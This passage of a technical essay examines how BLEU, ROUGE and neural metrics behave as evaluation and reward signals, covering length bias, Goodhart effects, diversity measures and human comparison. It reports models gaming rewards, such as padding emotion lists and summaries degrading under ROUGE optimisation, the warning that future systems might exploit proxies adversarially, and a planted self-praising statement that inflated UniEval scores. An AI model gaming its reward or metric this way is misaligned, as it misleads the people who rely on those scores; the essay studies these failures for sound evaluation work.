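Other recent projects have had to control length explicitly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a small language model to summarize several documents at once. In early trials, summaries grew to as much as five times the target length. The researchers added a separate reward for staying near the target:

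> length reward = e^(−|target length − summary length| / target length)

One version of their model was trained only on ROUGE and this length reward. On a collection of news articles, it scored 41.43 on ROUGE-1, below the 43.24 of a model fine-tuned on the references. On scientific papers, it scored 35.20, above the fine-tuned model's 33.61. Training for ROUGE didn't always produce the highest ROUGE, perhaps partly because the model also had to keep to the target length. Adding a reward for covering the documents' topics raised ROUGE-1 to 43.51 on the news articles and 36.16 on the scientific papers. A language model judge preferred this combined version to the fine-tuned one, but the comparisons didn't include the version trained on ROUGE and length alone.

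BLEU can also penalise answers for being too short. In one example from *Med-U1* (2025), which trained models on medical questions, the reference is a full sentence about the ratio of a fetus's weight to the placenta's. The model answered with the ratio alone, and its BLEU score was 0.01. *Med-U1* counted such short answers as correct, so it replaced BLEU with the average of ROUGE-L and an exact-match score.

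*AffectGPT-R1* (2025) rewarded a model for how well its list of emotion words matched a reference list. Adding synonyms didn't lower the reward, so the model learned to write long lists, and the researchers had to add a penalty for length. BLEU and ROUGE F1 already penalize unmatched words, which makes adding extra words a less effective way to raise the score.

None of these rewards favours variety, so developers who want it need to add a separate term. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), for example, rewards a model for diverse stories. It also adds a length penalty to keep the average length close to that of the original model, because length can affect the evaluation metrics directly. The paper acknowledges that differences in length can themselves be a desirable kind of diversity.

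### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The failures have different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal, and several can occur at once.

A regressional effect occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Some summaries have a high ROUGE because they are good, and others because they happen to use the same words as the reference. Suppose ROUGE and quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2 among summaries of one post. The best of 2,048 summaries by ROUGE would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average on ROUGE, but only about 0.7 on quality. Quality would still rise, though by less than ROUGE, so a regressional effect of this kind can't explain why summaries got worse as Stiennon and colleagues increased N.

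A score can rise without the text improving because of an extremal effect, in which optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which the score and quality were correlated. The Formula 1 summary is an example. Among summaries made of complete sentences, more matching words often mean better content, but that is little evidence of how good a string of fragments is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

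Causal effects arise when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. A translation much shorter than the reference often leaves something out, so length and quality tend to go together. Padding it to reference length with useless words raises BLEU but doesn't restore the missing content. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for learned rewards. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

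The fourth kind, adversarial, occurs when someone with different goals exploits the proxy. A competitor who cared only about a leaderboard could submit the single best-scoring caption for a whole test set, or answer each question by repeating it five times. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its 2022 models as unlikely to be capable of such strategies, but warns that later systems might be.

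El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimising a proxy is useless or harmful depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If extreme differences are common enough, pushing the proxy higher can move the system further from the goal. For ROUGE, this suggests that a few kinds of terrible text with very high scores may do more damage than many small errors in ranking ordinary summaries.

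### Why the results differ

Chang and colleagues had better references than the researchers who trained summarizers on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated those articles' reference summaries at 5.54 out of 7, below the 6.23 for copying the first three sentences. Length explained most of that gap, but a small gap remained after adjusting for it. In the 20 comparisons where the copied sentences won by the widest margins, 13 references omitted a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. Training for ROUGE against such references rewards a system for reproducing these faults.

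In *BLEUBERI*, the references' length seems to have mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts, it scored 42.4 with references by Claude and 41.9 with references by the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. With Gemini's references it scored 34.6, hardly above the untrained model's 34.3. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write no more than 512 during training. Against a 670-token reference, even the longest possible answer would have had a brevity penalty of 0.73.

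The starting model also matters, because reinforcement learning can only increase the likelihood of outputs the model already sometimes produces. Paulus and colleagues used a small network trained only on news summaries, so fragments were probably common among its samples. Qwen2.5-7B had learned from far more text and could write fluently, but it often didn't follow instructions. It once answered a request for headlines about renewable energy with a programming exercise about fruit, and almost any relevant answer would get a higher BLEU score than that.

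Results from different sets of training prompts support this explanation. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU raised the average test score from 34.3 to 45.3, while training on the 1,000 with the highest lowered it from 34.3 to 33.4. When an answer already resembles the reference, a further gain in BLEU is more likely to come from wording than from content.

Starting with a fluent model isn't enough to keep quality from falling, though. Stiennon and colleagues also started with a pretrained language model, but its summaries got worse when they selected too strongly for ROUGE. Chang and colleagues trained for only one pass through 5,000 prompts, so they may have stopped before reaching that point.

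There is weak evidence that BLEU training had already stopped improving the model. With 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 after BLEU training and 44.1 after training with the reward model. With 5,000 prompts, the scores were 44.6 and 45.9, respectively. These differences are small enough to be noise, and the additional prompts were also easier. A better test would continue BLEU training well beyond one pass and ask people to compare the answers at regular intervals. It should also allow answers much longer than 512 tokens, since longer answers could differ more in length from the references.

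## How should an evaluator interpret a fall in BLEU or ROUGE?

Suppose a team has replaced its news summarizer, and the new version's ROUGE-1 F1 is about three points lower on a 100-point scale. An evaluator can look for the cause in six steps:

1. Report precision, recall, length ratio and, for BLEU, the brevity penalty separately.
2. Cut the new output to the old length and score it again.
3. Check the references, and add more if possible.
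4. Score a second human text the same way, as a yardstick.
5. Check the facts in the new output.
6. Have people compare the two versions blind, at matched length.

Only the last two steps directly test whether the text is good. The first two take minutes, and their results help the evaluator decide what to ask readers and fact-checkers.

### Is the fall larger than chance?

An evaluator should first check whether the fall could be due to the choice of test texts, usually by bootstrap resampling. A program builds a new test set of the same size by drawing texts at random from the original, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. It scores the old and new versions of the system on this set, then repeats the process about a thousand times. If the new version scores lower in nearly every repetition, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

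Lavie and colleagues estimated that in WMT's 2025 competition, a BLEU gap of 0.87 points out of 100 gave 80% confidence that the BLEU difference was statistically significant, although many researchers use a threshold of 0.5. The gap had to be 3.0 points to give 80% confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly. They warn that these thresholds don't replace significance tests or human evaluation. The thresholds also apply only to the kinds of systems in that competition. A system that switches to freer wording can lose far more than 3 points and still improve, as in the translation experiment where BLEU fell by 8.9 points and the translators' ratings rose.

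### Splitting the score into its parts

The table shows one article from the team's test set, with a 60-word reference. A real analysis would repeat the calculation for every article and average the results.

| | Old summary | New summary | First 60 words of the new summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 110 | 60 |
| Matching words | 27 | 36 | 26 |
| Length ratio | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
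| Recall | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Recall rose by a third and precision fell by more than a quarter, but F1 fell by only 6%. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recommends reporting precision, recall and F1 together or giving recall more weight, because it found cases where a rise in precision hid a loss of content.

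A change in BLEU splits exactly into a part due to the brevity penalty (BP) and a part due to the precisions:

> ln(new BLEU / old BLEU) = ln(new BP / old BP) + average of ln(new pₙ / old pₙ) for n = 1 to 4

Suppose BLEU falls from 0.300 to 0.255 and the brevity penalty falls from 1 to 0.95. The logarithm of BLEU changes by −0.163 and the logarithm of the penalty by −0.051, so short output accounts for just under a third of the fall. Reading the four precisions separately also helps. If four-word precision has dropped and single-word precision hasn't, the new system is probably using the same words in different phrases.

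| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall up, precision down | Longer output whose added words match less often | Rescore at the old length, then check whether the added words are true and useful |
| Recall unchanged, precision down | Padding, repetition or content the reference lacks | Count repeated phrases and read the added sentences |
| Both down at equal length | Different wording or worse content | Score a second human text, check facts, then compare blind |
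| Brevity penalty below 1, precisions steady | Output shorter than the reference | Look for omissions |

### Rescoring at the old length

The first 60 words of the new summary contain 26 matches, one fewer than the old summary, and this lowers F1 from 0.450 to 0.433. The other 50 words add ten matches, a rate of 0.20, and lower F1 to 0.424. So a little under two-thirds of the fall comes from different wording or content at equal length, and the rest comes from the added words.

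Both parts of the split are tiny. To leave F1 unchanged, the added words needed a match rate of 0.217, half of 0.433. Ten of them matched, and an eleventh match would have raised F1. Differences this small are noise for a single article, but the same split averaged over several hundred articles would be informative.

Cutting a text can skew a comparison of scores. He et al. took the published summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, scored them against ten other human summaries of each article, then removed progressively more words from the end. The scores should have fallen steadily, but ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did not. He et al. suspect that summaries of the same article overlap most in their openings.

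In the worked case, the cut version is only an opening, while the old summary also has an ending. This probably favors the cut version, so the loss from wording may be larger than it looks. But a system with room for 110 words may also spread out its main points, which would make its first 60 words score lower than a summary planned for that length. Asking the new system for a 60-word summary avoids both problems, though the instruction may change what it writes. Dividing a summary's score by the score of randomly chosen sentences also adjusts for length, but it tends to overcorrect.

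### References and a human yardstick

Extra references raise BLEU a lot but often do little to make a comparison fairer, so the evaluator should first check whether the existing reference is good. In 2025, WMT's human raters scored the reference translations along with the systems' output. The reference alone ranked first for five language pairs, but it ranked around the middle or slightly below for three others. Lavie and colleagues compared how well each metric's ranking of systems agreed with the human raters in the two groups. Agreement was lower where the references were poor, by 0.151 for BLEU and by 0.043 for COMET-22, a neural metric that also uses the source text.

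If the team can pay for new references, some should be about 110 words long. The new summary can't score above 0.71 against a 60-word reference, however good it is, and the old summary has the same limit against a 110-word reference. If the old version scores higher with short references and the new one scores higher with long ones, the comparison depends mostly on length, and the team has to decide which length its readers want.

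The evaluator can also score one human text against another, as He and colleagues did to establish a baseline for each metric. Suppose a second journalist's 60-word summary has 25 matches, for an F1 of 0.42. A competent writer then scores about the same as the new version and below the old one, so the gap between the versions is poor evidence of a difference in quality. If the second journalist had scored 0.60, the team would have more reason to doubt both versions.

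Scoring a second human text can show that good writing may get a low score, provided that text is itself good, but a model that matches the human score doesn't necessarily write as well. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) adjusted the temperature of a model that generates news sentences until its BLEU matched that of human sentences, with both scored against a large collection of news text. The model's sentences were often incoherent at that setting. To get consistently good ones, the researchers had to lower the temperature until BLEU was twice the human level, which reduced variety.

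### Facts and a blind comparison

ROUGE doesn't measure whether the 50 added words are useful or true. Someone has to check each claim in the new summary against the article. This includes the claims in the first 60 words, where a changed verb can reverse the meaning but lower the score no more than a harmless synonym would.

Automatic metrics can miss even severe failures. In the 2025 competition, some systems translated English into Serbian in the wrong script, and Lavie and colleagues tested which metrics could detect translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. A second annotator achieved an F1 score of 0.86 on this task, compared with 0.73 for Claude 4, 0.42 for COMET-22 and 0.18 for BLEU. Each metric was scored at its best possible cut-off, which a team wouldn't know in advance.

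For the human comparison, the team should ask both systems for 60-word summaries and have readers choose between them without knowing which system wrote which. This tests the wording and choice of content. A separate comparison between the new system's 60-word and 110-word summaries tests whether readers want the extra material. Readers should see complete summaries, since one cut off mid-sentence will lose votes for that reason alone.

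One annotator isn't enough, because annotators often disagree. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, and human annotators fell below this for nearly all the language pairs and kinds of text in WMT's 2025 data. Almaghout and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yixiao Song and others in which annotators agreed more often about which translation was better when they marked both side by side. This is another reason to prefer paired comparisons here.

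The number of comparisons matters too. If the new version wins 60% of 200 votes on different articles, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the result is unlikely to be luck. A 55% win rate over the same number of votes could easily be chance.

### Measuring diversity fairly

If the new system also seems to use more varied language, the team should check that it does before blaming variety for the lower score. Distinct-1, which linguists call the type-token ratio, tends to fall as texts get longer, so it is unsuitable for comparing a 60-word summary with a 110-word one.

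The simplest remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. The moving-average type-token ratio does this by calculating the share of different words in every run of, say, 50 words and averaging the results. It misses a sentence that is repeated 100 words later, because the two copies never fall in the same run. Counting repeated phrases over the whole text detects such repetition.

Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, propose a measure that takes the desired length into account, the penalty-adjusted type-token ratio (PATTR):

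> PATTR = number of different words / (number of words + |number of words − target length|)

For a text shorter than the target length, the denominator of PATTR always equals the target length. Suppose a 200-word script has 130 different words and a 400-word script has 210. Dividing different words by total words gives 0.65 for the short script and 0.53 for the long one, so the short script looks more varied. With a target of 400 words, PATTR is 130/400 (0.33) for the short script and 210/400 (0.53) for the long one, so the long script looks more varied.

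PATTR therefore still depends on length. For scripts by Llama-3.1-8B, its correlation with length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with a target of 275 and 0.91 with a target of 400. Deshpande and colleagues also took ten scripts for each prompt, picked the most diverse one by each measure, and counted how often it came from the shortest quarter. If length played no part, this would happen roughly 25% to 30% of the time. For OLMo-2-13B, it happened 38% of the time with the moving average and 67% with a measure based on how much a program could compress the first 128 words. With PATTR and a target of 400 words, it happened less than 1% of the time.

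That suits Deshpande and colleagues' purpose, which was to select varied training texts of about a given length. It is unsuitable for diagnosing a fall in BLEU, because a team could decide the result by choosing the target. The moving average is a better default, though nobody in this study checked whether readers perceive the same differences in variety.

Length also affects measures of output diversity. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier work showing that longer texts tend to look more similar in pairwise comparisons. Before calculating self-BLEU, the evaluator should therefore collect the same number of outputs per input from both systems and cut them to the same length.

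### Comparing systems along a whole curve

A comparison at one temperature can be inconclusive, with the old system scoring higher on quality and the new one on diversity. The new system may have a better trade-off between the two, or the team may just have set its temperature higher. To find out which, Caccia and colleagues proposed generating text from each system at many temperatures, measuring quality and diversity each time, and plotting the results as a curve.

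If one system's curve is better at every level of diversity, that system is better whatever the user wants. If the curves cross, the better system depends on whether the user wants reliable text or variety. A team that needs a single number can calculate the area under each curve, but that number doesn't show where the curves cross.

Caccia and colleagues used this method to test generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a text generator to fool a second network that tries to recognise machine-written text. Several GANs had appeared to write better sentences than ordinary models trained to predict the next word of human text. The table compares one GAN, LeakGAN, with an ordinary model on news sentences. The scores count runs of up to five words.

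| Source of the sentences | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower means more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

At this temperature, the ordinary model scores better on both measures. Across the range of temperatures that Caccia and colleagues examined on the news data, it had a better trade-off than every GAN they tested. The GANs' apparent advantage came largely from producing less varied text.

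The quality axis was BLEU, and their own test had shown that incoherent sentences could score as high on it as human-written ones. The comparison still works as a criticism of earlier claims that relied on BLEU. A team deciding which system to release should use human ratings or error counts for the quality axis instead. More recent work uses other measures. For example, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) plots a reward model's score against a measure of how much the outputs differ in meaning, and compares methods by how much of the high-quality, high-diversity region they cover.

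### A single score for quality and diversity

Human raters can't notice what a system never writes, because they judge only the sentences in front of them. A system that produced the same excellent headline for half its articles could get perfect ratings if each rater saw only one. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) adds the missing information by using the probability that the system assigns to each text.

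Their score, HUSE, measures how hard it is to tell human text from the system's text:

> HUSE = 2 × error rate of a classifier that labels each text as human or machine

HUSE is 1 when the classifier can only guess, and so is wrong half the time, and 0 when it is never wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier needs to know only how likely people are to write a text and how likely the system is to write it. The system's probability is available directly. To estimate the human probability, they had 20 workers rate how typical each sentence was from 1 to 5. On Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often people had written the sentence.

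The classifier itself is simple. It places 100 human and 100 machine sentences on a plane according to the two numbers, and labels each sentence by a vote of its 16 nearest neighbours. Running it again with only the human ratings gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The drop in classification error from adding the system's probabilities must come from missing diversity, which gives

> HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

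The table shows what happened when Hashimoto and colleagues lowered the temperature of a system that writes news headlines.

| Temperature | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Diversity (HUSE-D) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

With human ratings alone, the change looks like a large improvement. HUSE shows that the system gained quality by giving up most of its variety. That loss matters more for stories or conversation than for headlines, since someone who reads one headline per article may never miss the variety. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks require only quality.

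HUSE also has practical limits. It needs the probability the system assigns to human-written texts, which a company selling access to a model may not provide. The ratings measure how typical a sentence is, so a false but ordinary sentence can get high ratings. A high HUSE score doesn't prove that a system is good, because a classifier with more information might still distinguish the system's text from human text.

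### Should evaluators retire BLEU?

The correlations with human ratings that made BLEU popular can be misleading when one system is much worse than the others. Nitika Mathur and colleagues raised this problem in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). Suppose people rate four systems at 70, 71, 72 and 73, and their BLEU scores are 31, 33, 30 and 32. The correlation is zero. Adding one terrible system with a rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 10 raises the correlation to 0.99, although BLEU still doesn't help an evaluator choose among the four good systems.

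The organisers of WMT's 2022 metrics competition went further. In the title of their results paper, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) lists it, they tell researchers to "Stop using BLEU" and call neural metrics "better and more robust".

The 2025 results complicate that advice. The table shows how well several metrics agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better, with less weight given to pairs whose order is uncertain. Lavie and colleagues then repeated the test without systems that developers had probably tuned to score well on automatic metrics.

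| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned to metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Control that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.495 |

BLEU did better than two leading neural metrics on the full set and about as well as COMET-22 on the reduced set. Much of COMET-22's weakness therefore came from the many systems optimized for it, an example of Goodhart's law affecting a replacement for BLEU. The texts were also longer, harder and fewer per language than in earlier years, so the ranking of metrics may not hold elsewhere.

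It apparently didn't hold in 2026. According to *Hy-MT3*, all the evaluators based on large language models clearly outperformed chrF, COMET-22 and xCOMET, a related neural metric, in that year's competition. The best reached a system-level agreement of 0.924, though that figure covers eight translation directions and isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures. Still, language model judges were the best at choosing between systems in both years, and a team that can afford one has little reason to base that choice on BLEU.

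BLEU's remaining advantages are that it takes little compute and is transparent. Anyone with the outputs and references can recompute it with the same settings years later and list exactly which phrases matched. A neural metric's score is much harder to trace back to the text. These are good reasons to keep using BLEU to flag results that need a closer look, but they don't make it a good basis for rejecting a system.

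### Blind spots of the replacements

Scores can still fall as text gets longer when a neural metric replaces BLEU. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six metrics that judge a translation without a reference. They started with the opening of a professional translation, which they treated as error-free, and added the following segments one at a time until the passage had five. Quality stayed the same, but all six metrics gave the longer passages lower scores in all ten languages. On a 100-point scale, MetricX-24 scores fell by 4 to 8 points, and scores from a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 1.8 to 8.6.

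A longer passage has more room for small flaws that the researchers overlooked, but they calculate that such flaws can't explain drops of that size. They traced the bias in MetricX-24 to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors. Giving the metrics a reference reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

The direction of the bias can change when the content is fixed. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 1,759 pairs of translations of the same passage, one shorter and one longer. Two professional annotators had judged each pair equal in quality without knowing which version was labelled as shorter. MetricX-24 favoured the shorter version 56% of the time for translations from English and 52% for translations into English. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer version 59% and 58% of the time. These biases are modest, but they could determine which of two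 closely matched systems ranks higher.

Length also affects summarization metrics differently. When Guo and Vosoughi shuffled summaries among articles, BERTScore fell as length increased, whereas ROUGE-1 rose. So if a longer summary scores lower on ROUGE but higher on BERTScore, length alone is less likely to explain the higher BERTScore. If it scores lower on both, the result is harder to interpret.

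Some neural metrics reward text that no reader would accept. He and colleagues tested UniEval, which scores a summary using a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it. They replaced real summaries with a short statement that the text was "a really coherent and consistent summary", along with yes answers to the questions. UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126. Overlap scores, which take little compute, are useful here because they fail in different ways from neural metrics. BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, though they stress that neural metrics still agree better with people overall.

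Language model judges also make mistakes. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic in WMT's 2025 data were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Annotators consistently gave these a score of zero, as the instructions required. Almaghout and colleagues found that four language models with the same instructions gave them high scores, apparently because the meaning was right. The best of the four agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly less in 20. Newer models may do better, but a team should compare any judge's scores with human ratings of the team's own texts before relying on it.

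### When the metric is also a training target

*BLEUBERI* showed that BLEU can be a usable reward, but when it is the reward, a rise in BLEU is no evidence that training has worked. Lavie and colleagues give the same warning about any metric used in training.

A team that optimises for ROUGE should monitor the results with at least one different metric that it never optimises for. That metric should not share a base model with the system, because He et al. found that evaluators built on the language models BART and T5 each favoured summaries from systems built on the same model. It also should not be closely related to the metric used as the reward. If the reward is ROUGE-1, for example, ROUGE-2 would probably rise with it for many of the same bad reasons.

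A team that uses human votes to choose a version of its model also needs to test the chosen version on new texts with new readers. Suppose the team saves 20 versions during training, all exactly as good as the original, and collects 100 votes comparing each one with the original. The true win rate is 50% for every version, but the highest-scoring one will win about 59% of its votes by luck. If the team picks that version and reports the 59%, it is mistaking noise for improvement.

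The team should also write down a stopping rule before training starts. For example, it might stop once the held-out metric has fallen at two checks in a row, or after a fixed number of steps. It might then release the result only if readers prefer it at matched length in the final test. Without such a rule, the team may be tempted to continue while ROUGE is still rising and to explain away signs that the text is getting worse.
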